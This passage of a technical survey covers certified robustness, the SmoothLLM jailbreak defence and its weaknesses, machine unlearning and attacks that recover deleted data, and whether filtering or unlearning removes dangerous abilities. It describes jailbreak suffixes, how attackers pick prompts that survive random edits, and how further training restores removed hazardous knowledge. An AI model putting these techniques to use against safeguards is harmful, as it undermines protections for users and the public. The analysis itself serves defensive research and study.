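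Randomized smoothing is easy to confuse with probabilistic robustness because both start by counting correct answers under random noise. In the earlier example, $f$ was right on 99% of noisy copies, with noise of typical length about 194. The vote converts this average-case fact about $f$ into a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier, but only for changes shorter than 1.16. The gap between these two lengths gives an idea of how much harder it is to withstand a deliberate attack than random noise.

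### What a certificate reveals about an image someone sends

Cullen and colleagues think that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main argument is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but the current answer may be wrong. In research papers, the experimenter knows the correct label of every test image and counts only correct answers, but a deployed system has no such labels.

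The classifier from the first section that always gives the same answer is an extreme case, but ordinary errors get certificates too. If a smoothed classifier labels 99% of noisy copies of a wolf as "husky", the formula gives that wrong answer a certified radius of 1.16. Certificates aren't meant to measure accuracy, so anyone who relies on one also needs evidence that the classifier is usually right on the kind of input it will receive.

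Attacked images can also have certificates. Suppose a correctly labelled image is 1.16 from a flat boundary, and an attacker moves it a distance of 2 straight across. It ends up 0.84 beyond the boundary, where the smoothed classifier gives the wrong answer with a certified radius of 0.84. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by this radius. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that attacked images may tend to have smaller certificates, since they often lie near a boundary, but no theory guarantees this.

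A certificate does give the defender some reliable information, although Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of one does. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the received image has a radius of 0.84, every possible original within 0.84 of it would have had the same answer. The defender therefore knows that nobody changed the answer with an alteration shorter than 0.84. This is true in the example, where the attacker needed more than 1.16. The information is useful if something limits attackers to small changes, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer is stable in that case. Without such a limit, the defender can't use the certificate to tell a clean image from an attacked one.

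Their third concern, based on their own 2024 work, is that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who learns that an image has a radius of 1.16 can skip every smaller change and search further out. The certificate still holds, because no change inside the ball would have worked anyway, but attacks outside the ball can take less computation to find. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This helps against outsiders who can only submit images and see labels, but anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the radius themselves.

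Defenders of certified robustness can reply that partial protection is better than none, and that researchers write for technical readers who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues agree with the first point, but expect the word "guarantee" to make organisations neglect other security measures. That prediction is about people's behaviour and doesn't count against the proofs. A sensible response would be to state the distance measure and the radius whenever someone calls a model certified, just as a privacy claim should include its unit.

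### Attacks that leave the ball

The usual argument for measuring distance works poorly for a certificate of radius 1.16. It holds that a small change is hard to notice, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to stay close to the original. The lengths of some simple changes to a 224 by 224 colour image show the problem.

| Change | Length | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value goes from its minimum to its maximum | 1.0 | Yes |
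| Every value changes by one brightness step | 1.5 | No |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1.7 | No |
| The image moves sideways by one pixel, if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05 | about 19 | No |
| A sticker covers 5% of the image and changes each value there by half its range | about 43 | No |

People would hardly notice any of these changes except the sticker, yet the certificate covers only the first. A slight rotation or sideways shift changes nearly every pixel value. If the radius were large enough to cover such changes, the ball would also include images that deserve a different answer. For example, erasing a six-pixel crossbar from a small image of a handwritten 7 may turn it into a 1, and the length of that change is only about 2.4.

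Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued more broadly in 2018 that research on adversarial examples had mostly studied toy games with no connection to a specific security problem. Real attackers seldom have to start from someone else's image and keep it almost unchanged. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or take a new photograph. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. The distance limit is more realistic if a person will also inspect the image, as when a fraudster alters a medical scan that a radiologist will look at. Even then, the fraudster could change every pixel value by one brightness step without being noticed. Seven years later, Cullen and colleagues found that the field still focused heavily on classifiers and distance limits.

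A better approach is to certify the changes that attackers make. For rotations, researchers can prove that the classifier's answer is the same for every angle in a range. For stickers, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi showed in 2020 that a counting argument is enough. Suppose a classifier votes separately on 224 overlapping vertical strips of an image, each 20 pixels wide. A sticker 40 pixels wide can touch at most 59 strips, so if the winning class leads by more than 118 votes, no sticker of that width can change the result, whatever is printed on it. The certificate would not cover two stickers far apart, or a rotation.

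Other attackers never touch the input. They alter the training data, an attack called poisoning, and a certificate around a test image gives no protection against it. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy for this purpose. They study systems that learn to act from recorded experience and earn a reward between 0 and $b$. If the training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the number of records an attacker can change, and the expected reward without poisoning is $J$, then the expected reward with poisoning is at least

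$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta).$$

In experiments, a guarantee designed to hide individual records also limited the damage from false ones. It kept the loss of performance to at most 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% of the data in earlier work.

### Certificates for language models

Gaussian noise makes sense for pixels because their brightness can change slightly, whereas words are discrete. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that certificates for language models therefore need a different mathematical basis. Counting the characters or words that change, the obvious substitute for distance, is a poor measure of meaning because adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewrite can keep its meaning.

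The best-known attempt is SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and others introduced in 2023. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request, and these strings tend to stop working when altered. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A separate classifier checks each response for signs that the jailbreak worked, and the system returns a response that matches the majority result.

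The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the added string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two language models with seven billion parameters. They found that the success rate fell steadily as more characters changed, but didn't reach zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

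$$\text{success rate} = 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

At $k$ = 6 this gives about 4%, and it never falls below 1.3%. The assumption behind the original certificate was therefore false for these models, although the proof was valid.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace it with a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after $k$ or more changes. (This ε is unrelated to privacy.) In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random. With $k$ = 6 and ε = 0.05, they recommend ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. Their formula implies a much higher chance, because each copy stops the attack with a probability of about 93%, and a vote among ten copies would fail less than once in 10,000 attempts.

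That figure depends on every attack having the same small chance of surviving, but the experiments measured an average over many attacks. Suppose the average is 5% because one attack in twenty survives almost any change of characters. Voting would then stop the other nineteen and let that one through nearly every time. An attacker can try many prompts and keep the ones that work, so the defender can learn little from the average about the prompts the attacker will use.

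Kumarappan and Mehrotra also acknowledge that their attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes, that the fitted curves may not apply to other models or attacks, and that they didn't test larger models. They note that attacks written in ordinary language withstand more changes than strings of odd characters do. This is a serious gap, because a persuasive request still makes sense with a few typing errors, and a defence that changed enough characters to destroy its meaning would also make honest requests unreadable.

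## Is a model retrained without the data the right standard for deletion?

The UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on them. Participants can withdraw at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Biobank then emails researchers to say that they may no longer use those participants' data. Deleting rows from a database is easy, but a model trained on those rows may still contain information about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which warned that erasure may require retraining the model or deleting it.

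Most research on unlearning therefore takes a retrained model as the ideal and looks for cheaper ways to reach it or come close.

### Exact unlearning

Training usually involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ginart and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the dataset and $D_{-i}$ the dataset without record $i$. A deletion method $R$ is exact if, for every dataset and every record,

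$$R(D, A(D), i) \stackrel{d}{=} A(D_{-i}),$$

where the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. Retraining from scratch always satisfies this, so the only difficulty is saving computation.

Deletion is easy for some models. A number can be deleted from a sum by subtracting it. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by looking up similar training examples, so deleting an example just means removing it from the stored set. Ginart and colleagues found two fast deletion methods for k-means, which sorts data into clusters around central points. One rounds each centre to a grid, so that removing one record rarely changes the result, and retrains only when the result would change. The two methods were on average over 100 times faster than retraining.

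For neural networks, the best-known exact method is sharded training, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

1. Split the data into separate shards, with each record in exactly one.
2. Train one model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' predictions, for example by a vote.
4. When someone asks for deletion, return to the copy saved before her slice and retrain only that shard's model from there.

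With 20 shards, a deletion affects at most 5% of the data. Sharding saves less retraining when many requests arrive together. If 60 people whose records are scattered at random across the shards request deletion at once, about 19 of the 20 models need retraining.

The method does not need a convex loss or any particular type of model, but the developer must choose it before training. Each model is also trained on only a twentieth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), this reduces accuracy only slightly on simple tasks, but complex tasks need additional techniques to limit the loss. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025), Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues write that they know of no exact method for neural networks that avoids retraining altogether.

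### Certified unlearning

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows why it is not enough to relax the standard and accept parameters close to those of a retrained model. Suppose one parameter is zero unless Alice's record was in the training data. If a deletion method shrinks that parameter from 0.8 to 0.001, it is very close to the retrained value of zero, but anyone who sees it can tell that her record was there.

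They instead borrow the form of differential privacy. A removal method $M$ gives ε-certified removal if, for every dataset $D$, record $x$ and set of models $T$,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P[M(A(D), D, x) \in T]}{P[A(D \setminus x) \in T]} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

A version with δ allows a small excess, as in differential privacy. Setting ε = 0 gives exact unlearning.

Guo and colleagues achieve this for linear models such as logistic regression. Before training, they add a random tilt to the loss, which moves its lowest point by a random amount. To delete a record, they take one Newton step,

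$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $w^*$ is the trained model, $\Delta$ is the deleted record's gradient and $H$ describes how the loss on the remaining data curves. This step jumps straight to the new lowest point if the loss is a perfect quadratic bowl, as in least-squares regression. Otherwise it misses slightly, and the random tilt hides the error.

For logistic regression, the gradient left over after one deletion is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, where $n$ is the number of records and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that makes the training loss curve more steeply. With a million records and $\lambda = 0.01$, that is about 0.01. The bound grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so it reaches 1 after 100. Once the random term added to the training loss can no longer hide the error, the developer has to retrain.

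Ayush Sekhari and colleagues proposed another definition in 2021, which Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, and many others now use. Let $U$ be the set of deleted records, $\bar{A}$ the unlearning algorithm and $S(D)$ some stored statistics about the data. The definition requires

$$\bar{A}(U, A(D), S(D)) \approx_{\varepsilon,\delta} \bar{A}(\emptyset, A(D \setminus U), S(D \setminus U)),$$

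where the symbol means that the (ε, δ) bound holds in both directions. The right-hand side runs the unlearning algorithm on a retrained model with nothing to delete, so a developer can train normally and add noise only when a request arrives.

An algorithm that replaces every model with random numbers also satisfies this definition perfectly. Sekhari and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately by deletion capacity, the number of records a developer can delete before the model's expected error exceeds a set limit.

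### Why deep networks are harder

The proofs behind Newton-step methods usually assume a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have, so there is no unique retrained model for the step to approximate. The matrix $H$ is also far too large to store, since it has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a one-billion-parameter model like VaultGemma.

Noisy fine-tuning avoids both problems. The developer shrinks the model's parameters to within a fixed distance of zero, then trains on the remaining data with clipped gradients and added noise, much as in DP-SGD. The noise gradually removes any trace of the starting parameters. The certificate holds for any network and any loss, but the method can severely reduce accuracy. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) found that it cut a small image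 classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

One objection to the certificate is that it demands too much, because it must hold for every possible starting model, including one with random parameters. Suppose the procedure produces a bad result only 1% of the time when it starts from a trained model. At ε = 1 and a tiny δ, it can then produce a bad result at most 2.7% of the time from a random start. If it also took far fewer steps than retraining, it would be a faster way to train a network from scratch, which is more than anyone should expect of a deletion method.

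Dolgova and Stich add the noise to one block of parameters at a time and assume that the original and retrained models are probably close together. This greatly reduces the loss of accuracy. However, they estimate the distance between the two models in their experiments and do not prove a bound on it, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is correct.

### How unlearning relates to differential privacy

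Differential privacy already implies a deletion guarantee, so a developer who trained with it can answer a deletion request by doing nothing, although the epsilons add up over several deletions. Guo and colleagues regard this as one end of a range, where accuracy is low and deletion takes no extra computation. They place full retraining at the other end.

Exact unlearning provides no privacy by itself. Ginart and colleagues point out that even a program that prints its entire dataset supports exact deletion, since it can print the dataset again without the deleted record.

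This difference allows certified unlearning to use less noise. Differential privacy has to hide a record in the worst possible dataset. Unlearning compares two models based on the same retained data $R$, so *Less Noise, Same Certificate* sets the noise by how much up to $m$ extra records $Z$ could change a result $f$ on that data:

$$\max_{|Z| \le m} \lVert f(R \cup Z) - f(R) \rVert.$$

The median of an even number of salaries is the average of the middle two. If salaries range from $0 to $1 million, one extra record can move the median by up to $500,000 in the worst case, where half the salaries are near zero and half are near the maximum. If the retained salaries nearest the median are $10 apart, an extra record moves it by at most $5, so the same certificate needs 100,000 times less noise.

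This shortcut doesn't work for differential privacy, because the amount of noise would reveal how closely the salaries cluster. The definition of unlearning permits that leak, because it doesn't protect the people whose data remain. But the developer must still have the retained data to use the shortcut, and calculating the right amount of noise could take a lot of computation.

If the retained data are gone, deletion may be impossible. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can lead to the same model but require different models after the same deletion. Suppose a model stores only the highest salary, $100,000. If the person who earns it leaves, the new highest could be $80,000 or $50,000, and the model doesn't contain the information needed to tell which. A model that can handle any deletion without the original data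 may have to memorise more of that data. Basaran and colleagues use a substitute dataset and add noise according to how much it differs from the original, but in practice they usually have to estimate that difference.

### When people choose deletions after seeing the model

Sharded training is exact only if deletion requests are unrelated to how the developer divided the data. Gupta and colleagues point out that people may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals, perhaps after researchers demonstrate an attack on it.

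The paper gives a simple example in which deletion requests that depend on the model's outputs break the guarantee. Every record appears twice in the dataset, and the developer scatters the copies at random over three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the label of any record it contains and otherwise gives a blank. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two-thirds of the records. Someone then requests the deletion of every record that the system labels correctly. The remaining pairs each have both copies in the same shard, so the system gets them all wrong. Full retraining would scatter the copies again and get about two-thirds right. The two outcomes differ so much that no finite ε describes the gap unless δ is very large.

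In the first section, the defender's random choices were safe because the attacker couldn't influence them. Here the developer still chooses at random, but the model's answers reveal the choice before the attacker picks which records to delete.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked sharded neural networks trained on three standard image datasets. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards became less accurate than the others more often than they would have after retraining from scratch without the deleted images. This attack required access to the individual models.

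Their remedy is to publish predictions with enough noise to hide the random division into shards. This is differential privacy for the developer's random choices, and a theorem then extends the guarantee to requests that depend on earlier predictions. They concede that the theorem gives no useful numbers in most realistic settings. Much less noise stopped their own attack and reduced accuracy only modestly, but a better attack might still succeed. Methods that draw fresh noise after each request don't have this problem.

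### Comparing the model before and after

Suppose a company publishes its total salary bill as $4,210,000, then Alice has her record deleted and the company publishes a new total of $4,140,000. Anyone who saw both figures knows that she earned $70,000. The second total is exactly what the company would have published without her record, so the deletion meets the strictest standard. But that standard considers only the new result, so it doesn't protect Alice from someone who also has the old one.

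The same attack works on trained models. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) explain that approximate unlearning changes a model's parameters by an amount close to the gradient of the deleted image, and an attacker can reconstruct the image from that change. Their defence alters the parameters without changing the model's predictions. It makes the attacks much less successful but does not stop them.

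Full retraining changes the model more, but it also leaks. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without a tenth of them. Their attacker knew the beginning of each deleted text and could see both models' probabilities for the next word. He scored each candidate word by

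$$p_{\text{after}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}\right)^{w},$$

with $w$ between 1.4 and 2, ignoring words that the earlier model considered very unlikely. Suppose one word has a probability of 40% in both models, and another has fallen from 30% to 10%. The earlier model alone would choose the first word. With $w$ = 2, the first scores 0.4 and the second scores 0.9, so the attacker chooses the word that the deletion made less likely.

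The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of a deleted text exactly.

| Deleted texts | Phi-1.5, earlier model only | Phi-1.5, both models | Llama 2, earlier model only | Llama 2, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 10.1% | 22.4% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | 7.0% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | 6.9% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

An attacker with only the later model, retrained without the deleted data, succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. On simulated patient records, the success rate rose from 14% with the earlier model to 21% with both, and was zero with the later model alone. Retraining therefore protects well against someone who arrives after the deletion, but it helps someone who saved the earlier model. The second kind of attacker is realistic when developers publish model weights, since people routinely keep copies. Adding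 unrelated texts during retraining barely weakened the attack, and adding enough noise to substantially weaken it made the model nearly useless.

Retraining avoids a leak created by some methods that use less compute. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied methods that teach a language model to refuse questions about deleted material. By searching for unusual refusals, they reconstructed up to 95% of the deleted questions without access to the earlier model. An attacker can learn almost as much from a refusal to discuss one patient's HIV treatment as from an answer.

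Differential privacy in the original training run protects Alice against an attacker who compares the original model with one retrained without her record. If the original run satisfies ε = 1 for her record, releasing both models still satisfies ε = 1 for it, because the second run never used it. But every retraining uses the records of everyone who stays. If each run has ε = 1, their total after ten retrainings is ε = 11, including the original run.

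### Protecting the people who stay

Deleting one person's record can expose people who never asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of the median. Suppose five people earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and the published median is $50,000. The highest earner then deletes her record. If the median of an even number of records is defined as the lower of the two middle values, the new median is $40,000, another person's exact salary.

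One could object that an exact median was never private, since the first release already revealed someone's salary. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task that can be done privately once but that no algorithm can do privately after deletions.

Roughly, their task involves a dataset that records which of $n$ people have some condition. The answers to a known list of $n$ counting questions together reveal almost everyone's status, even if each answer is moderately noisy. The dataset also contains some blank records, and their number determines which small batch of questions the organisation must answer. Answering one batch with noise can satisfy differential privacy. But an attacker who contributed the blank records can delete them a few at a time. Each group of deletions triggers the next batch, until he has approximate answers to the whole list and can reconstruct nearly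 the entire dataset.

The attacker must control more records as $n$ grows, but that number can grow as slowly as one likes. This version of the theorem uses a larger δ than usual. For a smaller δ, he needs more than about log(1/δ)/ε² records, or roughly 2,000 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, which is still very few in a dataset of many millions. The attack works against any algorithm whose answers stay accurate enough to solve the task, so better noise can't prevent it.

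Nobody is likely to set this task in practice, so the theorem shows that retraining can fail to protect people, not that it usually does. A second attack uses ordinary k-means clustering on a line, with exact centres. When the attacker deletes one of his own points, the boundary between two clusters shifts, and someone else's point may move across it. Suppose the left cluster had 100 points with an average of 2.00 and now has 99 with an average of 1.98. The point that left must be 200 − 196.02 = 3.98. The attacker can often work out the cluster sizes from the centres, because the sizes must be whole numbers. In simulations, this attack exposed several points the attacker didn't control.

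Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people who stay. An algorithm is "undeleted-safe" if some simulator, given only the first output and the deleted records $y_1, \dots, y_k$, can imitate everything the algorithm publishes afterwards:

$$\text{Sim}(A(D), y_1, \dots, y_k) \approx \big(A(D),\, A(D, y_1),\, \dots,\, A(D, y_1, \dots, y_k)\big).$$

An attacker learns nothing new from later outputs that they could have produced themselves. Stronger versions of this test cover attackers who choose their deletions as they go. The exact sum of a set of salaries passes, because anyone who knows the first total and the deleted salary can calculate the new total. The exact median fails, because the new median depends on another salary, which the attacker doesn't know.

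The definition also suggests a practical method, in which an organisation publishes a total once with differential privacy, then subtracts each deleted value from the published figure. People whose data remains keep their original privacy guarantee, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. Protecting the deleted values too would make the error grow at least as fast as the logarithm of that number. The method works for any model that can be calculated from a small set of counts, which excludes deep networks.

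### Whose interests each definition serves

Sanjam Garg and colleagues propose a still stricter standard, drawn from cryptography, in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). After a deletion, both what the organisation stores and what everyone else has seen must look as if the person had never contributed. The table compares how the definitions treat three simple systems.

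| Definition | Exact sum, updated after each deletion | Exact median, updated after each deletion | Exact median, never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unlearning | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Garg and colleagues | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Undeleted-safe | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

The last entry in the table is a serious limitation. An organisation that ignores every deletion request is undeleted-safe, because it never reveals anything new. The definition therefore has to be paired with a deletion standard. Garg and colleagues' definition protects the person who leaves against comparisons, but it also rules out a public noticeboard that lets people remove their posts, since others may already have read them.

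If someone objects to a company using her data, exact unlearning is the right standard, and certified unlearning with a small ε is a good substitute. If she fears exposure, the right standard depends on whether anyone kept the earlier model. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues think she should be free to accept the risk that someone compares the earlier model with the new one, but she can only make that choice if the company tells her about the risk. The people whose data stays in the model can't make that choice for her or for themselves, so the company should protect them without being asked.

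A guarantee against a weaker attacker may be enough when the main danger is a breach of the company's own systems. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that the usual definition of unlearning assumes an unrealistic attacker who might know all the remaining data. Their attacker can obtain only what the system has stored, so a system that learns from a small part of its data and discards the rest has less to protect and can delete faster. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who gets the discarded data elsewhere.

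Retraining gives a regulator a clear rule, but the regulator can't confirm from the finished model that a company followed it. Brimhall and colleagues cite work showing that a company can train on a record and then find batches of other data that would have led to the same parameters. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the training process. For certified unlearning, it should also ask what ε and δ are, how many deletions they cover, and whether they hold when people choose deletions after seeing the model. Gupta and colleagues worry that companies will advertise a deletion guarantee while using values of ε and δ too large for the guarantee to mean much.

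## Does removing training data remove a dangerous ability?

When Alice has her record deleted, she wants the model to stop depending on it. A developer who deletes virology papers wants to prevent malicious users from getting the model's help in making a weapon. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call the first aim data removal and the second capability control. They think unlearning suits privacy best, because a deletion request concerns specific records, whereas an ability can draw on knowledge from throughout the training data.

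A model can learn a dangerous ability even when no single training document has much influence on it. Suppose 10,000 web pages explain the same way of breaking into a computer system, and a developer trains a model with strong differential privacy for each page. The guarantee limits each page's influence, but the model may still learn the break-in method because differential privacy lets it learn what many records have in common.

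### What a retrained model can still do

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that even exact unlearning, which is equivalent to retraining the model without the removed data, doesn't control what the model can produce.

Removing training data may not remove a dangerous ability, partly because a model can generalise from the data that remain. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its developers used no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the training data included people's own photographs that showed him, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey. Similarly, a high-school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of high-school chemistry would also remove a great deal of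 harmless knowledge. Barez and colleagues argue that a model might likewise reconstruct a hacking attack from basic programming concepts.

A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model then adds little, because anyone who can find the right document can read it without help. But Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has a recipe for a dangerous molecule and uses the model to explain the parts they don't understand. For technical material, the explanation could matter more than the document.

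These arguments show that exact unlearning can't guarantee the loss of an ability, but not how much of the ability survives. A model that has to work out a result from textbook chemistry may well fail where a model trained on the answer succeeds.

The theory of unlearning does offer one useful guarantee here. Any attack on a model, including further training, is a calculation that starts from the model's parameters. If a developer has certified unlearning with parameters ε and δ, then for every attack,

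$$P[\text{success on the unlearned model}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[\text{success on a retrained model}] + \delta.$$

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, an attack that works on the retrained model 10% of the time works on the unlearned model at most about 11% of the time. The unlearned model is therefore nearly as safe as the retrained one, but the formula doesn't show how safe the retrained model is.

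Developers can't yet rely on unlearning methods to match retraining in large language models. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed methods published up to mid-2026 and found none that does so reliably. They regard matching retraining as the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, and the examples from Bogen and colleagues suggest that even this may not be enough.

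Removal also makes the model less useful to legitimate users. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Security professionals need much of the same information as criminals, so deleting it from the model takes it away from both.

### How easily forgotten facts return

Most unlearning methods for language models adjust the finished model until it stops giving certain answers, rather than retraining it from scratch. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how well the effect lasts in two three-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The facts to forget were about celebrities, such as which country someone comes from. Unlearning reduced Llama's accuracy on questions about these facts from 92% to zero, and Qwen's from 79% to zero.

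Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts. In a separate experiment, they instead used 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to those facts. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts that the models did not see again.

| Unlearning method | Llama, after 30% of the facts | Llama, after unrelated data | Qwen, after 30% of the facts | Qwen, after unrelated data |
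|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the right answers | 73% | 17% | 67% | 64% |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the topic | 76% | 14% | 47% | 24% |
| NPO, which trains the model to disprefer the right answers | 19% | 19% | 48% | 18% |
| SSIUU, the method that Yang and colleagues propose | 14% | 13% | 29% | 13% |

Random guessing would score about 33% on this test, so the lower scores are weak evidence that any knowledge returned. A rise from 0% to 17% might only mean that the model had stopped avoiding the right answers and started answering at random. The scores above 60% are much harder to explain that way, and in those cases the model must have kept most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

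Yang and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how strongly each internal unit pushed towards or against the right answer, before and after unlearning. The units that supported the right answer mostly kept doing so, while others began to push against it. Further training can disturb this opposing push, and the original knowledge then reappears. SSIUU penalises any growth in the opposing push, so it has to weaken the knowledge itself.

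Facts about celebrities aren't dangerous, and both models are small. But Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which models quickly relearned hazardous knowledge, in some cases after training on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data. A customer who trains a model on such data could therefore undo a safeguard by accident.

### Filtering before training

A developer can instead filter the dangerous material out of the data before training. Exact unlearning tries to reproduce the model that this would produce, so experiments on filtering show how much protection even perfect unlearning could give.

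O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered the training data in two stages to try to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious words. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining data.
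2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped this stage and removed every document that the word list had caught. They measured the result with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

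The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. Before any tampering, filtering was no better overall than circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal activity when the model processes harmful material. The two methods differed when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models with further training.

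| | Filtering before training | Safeguards added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the dangerous topic | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Earlier methods usually fail within several hundred steps |
| Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text | No return of the knowledge | Circuit breaking soon stops working |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | The model uses it | Circuit breaking makes the model worse at using it |
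| Further training combined with such a passage | Fails | Fails |

Filtering therefore withstood more than ten times as much further training as the alternatives. But the largest attack tested took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 if each chip costs $3 an hour to rent. Its 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the original training data. A well-funded attacker could afford far more training, and the experiment doesn't show how much it would take to overcome filtering.

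Another attack, which directly altered a filtered model's internal activity, was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the model tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also tried teaching filtered models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the test.

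The test covers knowledge of facts, and filtering should work better on facts than on skills. If a fact appears in only a few thousand documents, removing those documents leaves the model with little to learn it from. A skill like finding flaws in software draws on general programming and reasoning, which the developer wants the model to keep.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published figures for such a skill. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces a new version of Kimi K3, a language model with nearly three trillion parameters. The new version has had much more training, and Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software as this training went on. The company traced the improvement to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material from both, but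 kept general coding tasks. It made no cuts to K3's original pretraining data.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

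The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the later training had raised K3's score by 57 percentage points, and the cuts reversed only about a sixth of that gain. Most of the gain presumably came from the model getting better at programming in general. Filtering the original pretraining data as well might have had a larger effect, but the comparison can't show this. It also doesn't show how much further training an attacker would need to recover the lost 9.5 points.

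The result also depends on the difficulty of the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of 41 tasks when US and British government institutes tested it in July 2026. On a test that hard, the same cuts might have made a much larger or smaller difference.

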